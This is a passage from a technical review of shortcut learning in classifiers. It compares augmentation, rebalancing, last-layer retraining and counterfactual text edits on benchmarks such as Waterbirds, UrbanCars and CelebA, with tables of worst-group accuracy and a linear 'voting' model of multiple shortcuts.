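This is a limitation of removing a cue instead of randomising it. Training without patches doesn't reinforce their use, but it doesn't train the classifier to ignore them either. Adding patches to 46% of the malignant training images would have broken the correlation and also trained the classifier on examples where patches were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Nauta and colleagues inserted patches only for testing, so their results don't show whether this would have worked better. They also kept the network's feature-extracting layers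 fixed and retrained only the final ones, so any features that responded to patches were still available.

Inpainting may also have introduced a weak new cue, since all the inpainted areas in the training data were in benign images. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas of test images that had no patches, the original classifier's accuracy on malignant images fell from 90.2% to 87.0%, and the retrained classifier's fell from 86.8% to 79.3%. They see little evidence that the retrained classifier learned to associate inpainting with benign lesions, but its accuracy fell more than twice as much as the original's. They propose adding randomly inpainted images to the training data if the problem arises.

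### Waterbirds and selective mixing

Waterbirds is the most common test of this kind for photographs. Bird and background match in 95% of its training images, so a model that used only the background would be 95% accurate on similar data but 0% accurate on the two rare groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy.

In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on Waterbirds, CelebA (portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender) and other datasets. Upweighting gives rare groups more influence in training, and GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. DomainMix and LISA, the researchers' own method, both mix examples.

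| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Colored MNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| DomainMix | 76.4% | 53.0% | 65.6% | 48.0% |
| Upweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| GroupDRO | 91.8% | 90.6% | 87.2% | 68.6% |
| LISA | 91.8% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 73.3% |

LISA blends pairs of images as Mixup does, but it selects the pairs in one of two ways. The first blends two birds of the same kind on different backgrounds. The label stays the same while the background becomes a mixture, so the background no longer indicates the bird. The second blends different kinds of birds on the same background. If the result is 70% waterbird and 30% landbird, both on land, the label is also 70% waterbird, and the land background doesn't help predict it. On Waterbirds, LISA used the two strategies with equal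 probability.

Under both strategies, every pair contains one image from a common group and one from a rare group. For example, a waterbird on water can only be paired with a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Images from rare groups therefore make up half of the images LISA blends, compared with 5% of the original dataset. As a side effect, LISA rebalances the data as well as mixing it, which matters for interpreting the results.

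Upweighting, which only rebalances the training data, accounts for most of LISA's improvement. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 24.3 points, and LISA scored 1.2 points higher than upweighting. The gap between the two was larger on CelebA (6.0 points) and Colored MNIST (7.3 points), where LISA's blended images probably contributed more.

Yao and colleagues also compared LISA with ordinary Mixup, and they attribute LISA's gains to cancelling the spurious correlation rather than to additional data. The table is consistent with this, since DomainMix also creates blended images but did worse on Waterbirds than ordinary training. However, LISA, upweighting and GroupDRO all use background labels for every training image, which people applying a generic augmentation usually don't have.

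Waterbirds scores from different studies are hard to compare. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% here, but 70.0% and 78.1% in the two studies discussed earlier. A method's improvement over the baseline in the same study is therefore more informative than its final score.

### Generated edits

Image generators can give a bird a new background without blending two photographs. In Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, a method called ALIA does this in four steps:

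1. A captioning model describes the training images.
2. A language model condenses the captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings that don't mention the class, such as "near a lake".
3. An image generator edits the training images to match these descriptions.
4. Two filters remove failed edits. One checks that the picture still shows a bird, and the other uses a classifier trained on the original images to remove edits that changed too little or altered the bird itself.

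The comparison included CutMix, RandAugment, images generated from text alone and additional real photographs. Each method added the same number of images, so dataset size alone can't explain the differences. According to *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024), ALIA's class-balanced accuracy on Waterbirds was 7% higher than other augmentations', and only real photographs gave better overall accuracy. Class-balanced accuracy averages over the two kinds of bird and can hide low accuracy on a group, so this result can't be compared with LISA's 89.2%.

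The edits probably helped partly by weakening the correlation between bird and background. Dunlap and colleagues enlarged their datasets by 20 to 100%. If the generated backgrounds are unrelated to the kind of bird, this would reduce the share of images whose background matches the bird from 95% to between 87.5% and 72.5%. The background would still be a useful cue, whereas LISA's pairing removes its predictive value.

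The second filter may be counterproductive. If the original classifier relies on backgrounds, it will confidently classify a waterbird in a forest as a landbird. The filter discards edits that lead to confident errors, on the assumption that they damaged the bird, so it would remove some of the edits that do the most to break the shortcut.

On camera-trap pictures, ALIA raised accuracy at new locations from 67.5% to 84.9%, more than adding the same number of real photographs from other locations did. But the descriptions of settings used for the edits came from empty pictures of the test locations, which Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge may partly explain the advantage over real photographs. The edits seem to have helped mainly by adding variety that suited the test, so the gain isn't evidence that the model stopped using a particular shortcut.

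These figures need some caution because Dunlap and colleagues later reported on their code page a bug in how they saved their models, and said they were rerunning the experiments. In the new runs, traditional augmentation beat ALIA on CUB, a dataset of bird species with no deliberately planted background cue.

Later methods give researchers more control over what the generator produces. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) refines the prompts using feedback from the model being trained, and reports better results than ALIA with less generated data. *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (Parast, 2025) uses a generator to balance groups. Parast criticises an earlier method, which cut out and recombined parts of images, for producing pictures that were poorly composed and hard to control.

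### Leaving the images unchanged

Some of the strongest current methods don't alter images. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's internal features and replaces only the final classifier, using data in which the shortcut is less predictive. It relies on the observation that a network can encode the bird's shape even if its original classifier mostly used the background. The skin-lesion experiment similarly changed only the final layers, and the model still relied considerably on the cue after a large improvement.

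Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, retrain a network's last layer without shortcut labels. They use several networks to find training images that look unusual for their class, such as a waterbird on land. For each network's selection, they check whether removing the difference between usual and unusual images moves the unusual ones closer to their own class in the network they want to correct. They then train a new final layer on data where the selected images appear more often. On four standard benchmarks, this gave the highest worst-group accuracy among the compared methods that don't use shortcut labels.

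This approach addresses a weakness of every experiment with a known cue. Li and colleagues point out that the model may use a different cue from the one people have labelled. A method that performs well on Waterbirds with background labels may therefore do little for a dataset whose shortcut nobody has noticed.

Rebalancing is also a useful standard for judging augmentation. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing with methods that separate the disease and the cue within the network's representation. They repeated images from rare combinations of label and cue, which removed the correlation between the two without creating new images. Copying images by class alone can instead strengthen a shortcut, as in the earlier example with cows and camels.

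The experiments used three datasets. In handwritten digits, thickness was correlated with the digit's value. In chest X-rays, the patient's sex was correlated with fluid around the lungs. In eye scans, the researchers planted a frequency cue by weakening a narrow band of spatial frequencies, mostly in scans with signs of disease. The cue agreed with the label in 95% of training images and disagreed with it in 95% of the test images used for the table. The scores are AUROC, the probability (in percent) that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50.

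| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Separation penalty | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Rebalancing and separation penalty | 98 | 85 | 98 |

Rebalancing recovered most of the lost performance, and more varied data can't explain the improvement. Adding a penalty for statistical dependence between the parts of the representation that encode the label and the cue helped mainly on the eye scans. A different penalty, based on mutual information, worked about as well without rebalancing, but training took much longer.

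All methods scored 98 or 99 on the original eye scans, which had no planted filter, so testing only on those would not have revealed the shortcut. On the digits, the benefit depended on how often the cue and label agreed. The methods made little difference when agreement was 85% or lower, but several gained 25 to 30 points at 98%.

The eye-scan results also confirm that a network can encode a cue without relying on it heavily. A simple classifier could detect the planted filter from the part of the representation meant for the disease with 84% accuracy after ordinary training, 80% after rebalancing and 55% after rebalancing with the penalty. These networks had to predict the cue as well as the disease, which may have made the cue more prominent in their representations.

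Müller and Berens did not test image augmentation, so their study doesn't show how it compares with rebalancing. But their results, like those for upweighting on Waterbirds, suggest that augmentation requiring cue labels should at least outperform simple rebalancing before anyone attributes its gains to the altered images.

### Masking and attention

Some recent methods try to control which parts of an image a model uses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search for the regions whose removal pushes a model toward a wrong class. They fill these regions with blurred or averaged content and train on the edited images with their original labels. For a CLIP model, accuracy rose by 5.7% on ImageNet and by 18.0% on artistic renditions.

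It isn't clear that this removed a shortcut. In Chen and colleagues' main illustration, the model recognises a swan by its head, neck or wings alone, and all three are core features. Hiding one makes the model more likely to use the others, much like the partial feature removal discussed earlier. Accuracy on familiar images also rose, whereas removing a useful shortcut often lowers it. Because they did not plant a known cue, we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from breaking shortcuts and how much from more varied images.

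In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) guide a robot model's attention without hiding any pixels. A small network, trained on images that people annotated, predicts a mask marking the robot and the objects that matter for the task. While the main model learns from demonstrations, an extra loss term trains it to direct its attention to the marked area. After training, the main model doesn't need the mask.

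Sun and colleagues tested four models in simulation and one of them, π0.5, on a real robot arm. The changed scenes in simulation contained three to five irrelevant objects. In the real world, they included unused furniture parts, socks or an open cabinet door. The table shows π0.5's average success rates over eight simulated and five real tasks.

| Scenes | Ordinary fine-tuning | With attention guidance |
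|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar | 83% | 88% |
| Simulated, changed | 41% | 71% |
| Real, familiar | 60% | 69% |
| Real, changed | 27% | 53% |

Both versions learned from the same demonstrations, so more varied demonstrations can't explain these gains. But the guided version also received human judgements about what matters in a scene. Overlap between the model's attention and human-drawn masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93 in familiar simulated scenes, but this is weaker evidence than the success rates because the extra loss trained the model to increase almost exactly this measure.

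Most of the changed scenes also don't test a shortcut in the strict sense. A sock that never appeared in the demonstrations can't have been correlated with success, so a robot that fails when it sees one may only be reacting to something unfamiliar. The cabinet task is closer to a test of a shortcut, because one door stayed closed throughout training and the model could have learned to rely on its appearance. When Sun and colleagues opened that door, the model succeeded in 23% of attempts (about 7 of 30) with ordinary fine-tuning and 53% (about 16 of 30) with attention guidance.

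## Several shortcuts at once, and edits that go wrong

Most of the experiments described so far involve one known shortcut, but ordinary photographs contain many cues. A picture of a cow may show grass, a fence and a photographer's watermark, and an augmentation that randomises the grass leaves the other two as predictive as before. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained to ignore one shortcut often did worse when another was misleading.

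### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting pictures together. Each image has a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a smaller object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The scene is either urban (an alley or a crosswalk) or rural (a forest or field road), and the object is either street furniture, such as a stop sign, or a farm animal.

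In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 images. In the test images, matches and mismatches are equally common. Each gap in the table is the drop in accuracy from the familiar-data figure when only the background, only the object, or both don't match the car.

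| Training | Accuracy on familiar data | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| AugMix | 98.2% | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 |
| Mixup | 98.3% | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

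The last three rows come from a method that discards training images until every combination of car and labelled cue is equally common. Balancing by background removed the background gap but more than tripled the object gap. Balancing by object did the reverse. Balancing by both fixed both gaps, but it left only about 80 training images, so accuracy on familiar data fell to 71.1%.

Losing data can't be the only reason the object gap widens when a single cue is balanced. Balancing discards 90% of the images, which could by itself make a network rely more on an easy cue. But GroupDRO keeps all the images, and it also widened the object gap to 26.9 points when it used only background labels.

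Some of the other differences are too small to mean much. Li and colleagues count any increase in a gap as a deeper shortcut, even AugMix's change from 11.2 to 12.1 points. CutMix is a much clearer case, because it nearly tripled the background gap. Li and colleagues also found that it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.9% to 47.4%.

They attribute this to CutMix's mixed labels. Each image's share of the label equals its share of the picture, so the network learns to weigh evidence by area. In UrbanCars, the car fills at most a quarter of the picture and the object at most a sixteenth, which leaves more than two thirds for the background. This supports the earlier extrapolation from Oh and Yun's proof, which was that a patch of grass should count as much as a patch of cow under CutMix.

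Methods that try to infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes had a similar problem, because the network learned the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, its answers matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. When the brief training lasted one pass, JTT reduced the background gap to 8.1 points but widened the object gap to 13.3. With two passes, the object gap was 5.3 points and the background gap was 23.3.

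Researchers still use UrbanCars, partly because its layers allow clean comparisons. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), for example, compares pairs of images with an identical car and object but different backgrounds.

### The ImageNet watermark

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had added deliberately. In ImageNet, many training pictures of the class "carton" (cardboard boxes) have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, probably because the pictures come from box manufacturers' websites. None of the carton pictures in the validation set have this watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall.

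To test for the shortcut, Li and colleagues printed a semi-transparent Chinese watermark on every validation image. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell by 26.7 points, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The rise is the better evidence, because a watermark could lower overall accuracy just by obscuring the picture. Other text, such as English letters, had weaker effects, with the letters lowering overall accuracy by about 6 points. Even CLIP models not trained on ImageNet were 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons with the watermark. A large public dataset used to train some of these models also contains watermarked cartons.

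Li and colleagues then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with augmentations aimed at particular shortcuts. The background gap here is the drop in accuracy when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own class.

| Augmentation | Overall change with watermark | Change on cartons | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25.4 | +30 | −5.2 |
| Random watermarks | −5.8 | +14 | −5.3 |
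| Stylisation | −25.9 | +36 | −5.7 |
| New backgrounds | −25.0 | +36 | −4.7 |
| All three, one last layer | −6.7 | +18 | −5.1 |
| All three, separate last layers | −6.2 | +10 | −3.8 |

Random watermarks removed most of the watermark's effect. Stylisation and new backgrounds seem to have increased it on cartons, and Li and colleagues point out that both leave the characters visible or make them stand out more. But the validation set has only 50 carton images, so the increase from 30 to 36 points amounts to three images. The evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect is therefore much stronger on UrbanCars than on ImageNet.

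The last row shows Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method. It trains one final layer for each augmentation and another classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets for a given image. On UrbanCars, it reduced the gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It requires users to know the types of shortcut in advance, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may increase reliance on any that users miss.

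### Cues as votes

Li and colleagues left a theoretical explanation to future work, and Alavi provided one in November 2026. It builds on the linear model introduced earlier, in which a cue that agrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the training examples gets a weight of log(ρ/(1−ρ)). Each cue in a picture adds its weight to the score of the class it indicates. An augmentation covers a shortcut if it fully randomises it, and the shortcut's weight is then zero.

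Suppose the core feature agrees with the label 85% of the time, one shortcut 90% and another 80%. Their weights are 1.73, 2.20 and 1.39. A shortcut is "flipped" in a group of pictures if it points to the wrong class there. For any group in which the core feature is right, the margin is

core weight + weights of uncovered shortcuts that agree − weights of uncovered shortcuts that are flipped.

The model classifies the group correctly if the margin is positive.

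| Covered | Neither flipped | 90% shortcut flipped | 80% shortcut flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +5.32 | +0.92 | +2.55 | −1.85 |
| 80% shortcut | +3.93 | −0.46 | +3.93 | −0.46 |
| 90% shortcut | +3.12 | +3.12 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Both | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

Without augmentation, the model gets pictures right when only the 90% shortcut is misleading, because the core feature and the 80% shortcut together outweigh it. Covering the 80% shortcut leaves the core feature's 1.73 against the 90% shortcut's 2.20, so the model follows the 90% shortcut in every picture and gets this group wrong. If the augmentation covers the 90% shortcut instead, the model gets all four groups right.

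In general, covering a shortcut makes the model misclassify a group it previously classified correctly if the shortcut favored the correct class for that group and its weight is at least as large as the group's margin. In the example, the weight of 1.39 exceeds the margin of 0.92.

The weight on the 90% shortcut is 2.20 both before and after the change. In this model, then, the Whac-A-Mole effect can occur without the model learning the remaining shortcut more strongly, as long as another cue stops counteracting it. Li and colleagues describe the effect as increased reliance on other shortcuts, but either mechanism could produce a larger gap on UrbanCars.

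The balanced UrbanCars results fit the voting rule well. Once balancing by background removes the background's weight, accuracy on cars with the wrong object shouldn't depend on whether the background matches. The gaps in the two cases were almost equal, at 36.4 and 35.8 points. After balancing by object, the corresponding gaps were 60.2 and 62.4 points.

### Why the worst group doesn't get worse

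The group with the smallest margin is always one in which every uncovered shortcut is flipped. Its margin is the core weight minus the sum of the uncovered shortcuts' weights, so covering another shortcut removes one term from that sum. In the example, the smallest margin rises from −1.85 to −0.46 when the augmentation covers the 80% shortcut, to +0.35 when it covers the 90% shortcut instead, and to +1.73 when it covers both.

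Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, although it may not rise immediately. Covering the 80% shortcut raises the number of misclassified groups from one to two, but worst-group accuracy stays at zero. The groups that get worse are ones for which a shortcut had happened to give the right label, so they weren't the worst group before.

The formula also shows that an augmentation doesn't need to cover every shortcut. The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, and the quickest way to reach that point is to cover the shortcuts with the most weight first. According to Alavi, *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal*, a 2022 paper by Zheng and Makar, had already shown that removing only some of the shortcuts can be enough.

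Covering a shortcut lowers accuracy on familiar data. Before augmentation, the model in the example effectively takes a majority vote among the three cues and is right 94% of the time. Once augmentation covers the 90% shortcut, the model follows the core feature and is right only 85% of the time.

These results assume that the augmentation alters every training picture. If it randomises the 80% shortcut in only half of them, the shortcut still agrees with the label 65% of the time and keeps a weight of 0.62. The group that the model misclassifies under full coverage then has a margin of +0.16, so the model classifies it correctly. In Alavi's simulations, altering only half of the examples prevented about two thirds of the predicted losses, but the worst group benefited less because the shortcuts targeted by the augmentation kept some weight.

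### Edits that change the true label

An edit can also go wrong by changing the object itself. Suppose an image generator replaces a pasture with sand but also turns the cow into something like a camel, and the picture keeps the label "cow". An automatic checker, or validator, should reject this picture, but validators make mistakes. If a fraction δ of the accepted edits are bad in this way, the core feature agrees with the label less often. Its agreement falls from p to

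p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ.

In the example where augmentation covers the 90% shortcut, the core feature has to outweigh the remaining shortcut, which agrees with the label 80% of the time. With 7% bad edits, the core feature's agreement falls from 85% to about 80%, the same as the shortcut's. With more bad edits, the model fails whenever the remaining shortcut is flipped. If the augmentation covers both shortcuts, no shortcut competes with the core feature, and the model tolerates up to 50% bad edits. Unequal classes reduce the tolerance because the model then also favors the more common class.

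In data without noise, a single bad edit can be enough to make a model misclassify the worst group. Suppose the core feature and a watermark always match the label in training, and the augmentation randomises the background. One bad edit shows a camel with a cow watermark and the label "cow". The worst group at test time contains real camels with cow watermarks. A model that ignores backgrounds can't distinguish these pictures from the bad edit, so if it learns to label the bad edit "cow", it must label them "cow" too.

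Alavi simulated this case with 1,000 training examples. With one bad edit, worst-group accuracy fell to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent. With ten, it took 67 steps. The core feature still had substantial weight at that point, so checking only the weights could have missed the failure. Penalizing large weights helped because the model no longer had to fit every example, and the strongest penalty allowed up to 30 bad edits. The model is also this fragile only when the watermark is perfectly reliable in training. A single genuine picture with the wrong watermark would keep gradient descent from eventually discarding the core feature.

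### Tests on deep networks

Alavi's simulations of the linear model closely matched the theory, but this mainly confirms the calculations. The neural network experiments are a more demanding test. In the largest set, Alavi planted four shortcuts in CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained ResNet-18 networks for all 16 combinations of covered shortcuts, with five random seeds each, and tested them on all 16 combinations of flipped shortcuts.

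When the augmentation covered none of the four shortcuts, the networks were 99.2% accurate on familiar data and 0% accurate on the worst group. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. The worst group's margin rose with each additional shortcut covered.

Accuracy often fell in individual groups, as predicted. Each of the 32 ways to cover one more shortcut affects 16 groups, for a total of 512 possible changes in accuracy. Of these, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of the significant ones went in the predicted direction. When the newly covered shortcut had been pointing to the right class and another shortcut was still misleading the network, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

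Methods that rely on group labels did poorly here, with GroupDRO reaching 34.4% on the worst group. With four independent shortcuts, all four are misleading in only about one picture in 160,000, so the training set of 8,000 pictures probably had none for rebalancing to give more weight to. Editing can create such pictures, which gives augmentation an advantage over the rebalancing methods that did well with a single shortcut.

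Covering some shortcuts did not help with the others. In a version with eight planted shortcuts, Alavi covered only the first four, and average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only the other four were misleading.

The effect also appears in more realistic pictures, but is smaller. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% when only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered and to 98.2% with both covered. The losses were probably small because a pretrained network recognises birds well, so the core feature had a large weight.

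Bad edits did more damage. Alavi pasted in birds of the wrong class but kept the original labels. With only the background covered, 5% of such edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The theory had predicted a tolerance of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both covered. Correcting for the fact that only 21% of the birds were waterbirds lowered these predictions to 3% and 21%, which matched the results. But Alavi derived the correction after seeing the original prediction fail, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

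Penalizing the model for giving different answers to an original and its edited copy made bad edits more harmful. With 10% bad edits and both shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it. The matching methods of Bai and colleagues use the same idea, so they probably also depend heavily on clean pairs.

### Where the linear model falls short

Some of the network results contradict the theory. Covering a shortcut should have no effect on groups in which every misleading shortcut is already covered, but accuracy there fell by 8.5 points on average. Alavi attributes the drop to cats and dogs that are hard to recognise, which the network had classified correctly only with the help of a shortcut. In the cat and dog pictures, bad edits lowered accuracy gradually, whereas the linear model predicts a sharp threshold.

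The theory assumes that the model can use the core feature, but a network may never have learned it. When Alavi retrained only the last layer of the networks trained from scratch, worst-group accuracy reached 19.0%, compared with 95.7% for the pretrained network on Waterbirds with watermarks. Retraining the last layer only reweights existing features, so it can't help if the network has no feature for the animal.

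The model also depends on the shortcuts being independent of each other within each class, but grass and fences tend to appear together in real pictures. Because they carry overlapping information, a classifier may give each a modest weight, and shift weight to the fence once an augmentation randomises the grass. It would then rely on the fence more than before, and subtracting votes would underestimate the harm.

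### PEEL

Alavi turned the theory into a method called PEEL, for Propose, Edit, Evaluate and Learn:

1. Propose types of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to images and have a validator reject the ones that seem to change the object.
3. Measure how much each type changes the model's output, compared with harmless edits such as mirroring. Keep the types with a clearly larger effect.
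4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type, and discard the type if the share of bad edits could plausibly exceed 15%.
5. Retrain the model on edited images, and repeat until no new type of edit stands out.

In the linear model, this procedure ranks the shortcuts from heaviest to lightest. It measures changes in the model's output score because counting changed predictions can miss shortcuts. With eight planted shortcuts, randomising one rarely changed a prediction, since the other seven were usually enough to keep it the same. A test based on changed predictions detected no shortcuts in three of five runs, while PEEL detected all eight in every run.

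The audit also raised worst-group accuracy from 60.8% to 71.3% on the cats and dogs with four shortcuts. These audits used known ground truth or a second AI model, so they don't show how well people would do the auditing.

The benchmark results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. Exact edits are possible only when researchers have the separate layers of each image and can swap the background without touching the object. For the generated edits, a vision-language model described the pictures that were hardest and easiest for the classifier. A language model used the differences to identify suspected shortcuts, and an image generator made the edits. The table shows worst-group accuracy. Spawrious contains pictures of dog breeds that appear in different locations in training and testing.

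| Benchmark | Ordinary training | PEEL, generated edits | PEEL, exact edits | Best method using group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.2% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | – | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 73.2% | – | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | – | 44.1% |

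With exact edits, PEEL beat every method that used group labels, and all three gaps on UrbanCars were close to zero. JTT again reduced the background gap but widened the object gap, as Li and colleagues had found. These results show what edits can achieve when they are perfect and the candidates include the right ones. When Alavi had the language model choose from the exact edits based on the classifier's mistakes, it chose correctly, and worst-group accuracy was within a point of PEEL's.

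With generated edits, PEEL beat ordinary training on five of the six benchmarks, but it did worse than with exact edits wherever both were available. ShortcutProbe, which retrains only the last layer and doesn't use group labels or edit images, did better than PEEL with generated edits on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA.

### Why generated edits fell short

The generator rarely damaged the object, because Alavi masked it before editing. At most 0.3% of the training images had an altered bird or car. The bigger problem was that many edits changed too little. Only 14 to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the type of background, although some weren't meant to. None of the generators Alavi tried could reliably add or remove a watermark. A shortcut that survives most of the edits keeps much of its weight, as in the half-edited example.

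On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, the edits made the result slightly worse. In one of three runs, the audit rejected the direct edit of gender, leaving only edits to beards and a sports-stadium background. In the other two runs, it rejected every edit, so the method returned the original classifier.

Without the mask, one widely used generator redrew the object in at least 75% of its edits, and the validator accepted many of these. Between 38% and 81% of the accepted edits had an altered object, far above the tolerances in the theory.

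Using a network to learn the edits worked no better. Alavi trained one to find edits that affected the classifier's prediction while CLIP still recognised the object. The network mostly painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79 to 92% of the edits that damaged it. CLIP also relies on backgrounds and watermarks, with a worst-group accuracy of 73.6% on the watermarked Waterbirds. Like the filter in Dunlap and colleagues' method, such a validator may reject some of the edits that would most reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

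However, choosing edits carefully isn't always necessary. In a test on text, training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting worked at least as well as training on PEEL's selection (64.7% accuracy versus 62.4%).

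## Counterfactual text for classifiers and reward models

Cropping or blurring a photograph of an animal usually leaves the animal recognisable, but text has no equally safe alteration. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" reverses its meaning. Researchers therefore rewrite texts to break spurious correlations. The best-known method, counterfactually augmented data, pairs each text with a version that has a different label but otherwise differs as little as possible. This edit changes the core feature and the label and keeps everything else, whereas recolouring the grass in a photograph changes the shortcut and keeps the label.

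### Edits that flip the label

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make such edits for two tasks. In the first, workers turned positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. This produced 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training and 488 for testing.

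The other task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Workers revised only the premise or only the hypothesis so that the pair fit one of the two other labels. This gave four revised pairs for each original and added 6,664 pairs to the training set.

To see how this breaks a spurious correlation, suppose a worker receives the positive review "A romantic comedy set in Rome, with charming leads" and changes "charming" to "wooden" and the label to negative. The word "romantic" now appears once under each label. Now suppose 100 reviews contain the word, 80 of them positive. If workers flip all 100 and leave the word alone, it appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and its weight in Alavi's linear model drops from 1.39 to zero. Nobody had to identify "romantic" as a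 shortcut, which is an advantage over targeted augmentation.

Kaushik and colleagues tested classifiers on both kinds of review. The table shows accuracy for a linear classifier based on word counts and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
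| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on revised ones, where the unedited words still point to the old label. Doubling the number of original reviews barely helped. Adding revised reviews did help, though it lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points. "Romantic" and "horror" were among the most heavily weighted words after training on either set alone, but they no longer predicted sentiment after training on both. BERT had much less trouble with revised reviews even when trained only on originals, perhaps because its pretraining included text in which these correlations don't hold.

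Results on other sources are more convincing than results on revised test reviews, which resemble the revised training reviews. Training BERT on a mix of original and revised reviews, instead of the same number of original reviews, raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

On natural language inference, BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs was 77.8% accurate on ordinary test pairs and 44.6% accurate on pairs with a revised premise. Training on a same-sized mix of original and revised pairs changed these figures to 73.5% and 64.6%. Training on all 500,000 original pairs gave only 54.3% on revised premises, so including revised pairs helped more there than adding many more original ones.

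Natural language inference data also contain a known shortcut because the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. A network given only hypotheses reached 60.2% accuracy after training on 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% after training on the combined set. Always choosing the most common label would give 34.7%, so the edits weakened the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

### When the edits miss core features

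Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, object that workers edit only some of the features that determine the label. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and workers always create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", though changing "two" to "three" would also work. Because the number stays the same while the label flips, the model learns to ignore the number.

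Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model whose core and spurious features have equally strong signals. Let m be the share of the core signal (measured as squared length) that the edits change. Under their assumptions, a model trained without edits differs from the ideal one by a mean squared error of 1/6, and a model trained with incomplete edits by

(1 − m)/(2(1 + m)).

The edits do harm at m = 0.25, where the error is 0.30, and help at m = 0.8, where it is 0.06. The two methods have equal error at m = 0.5. Joshi and He's proposition puts this point at about 0.77, which doesn't seem to follow from their equations. Incomplete edits still remove the reliance on the spurious feature, but they do harm because core features are lost along with it.

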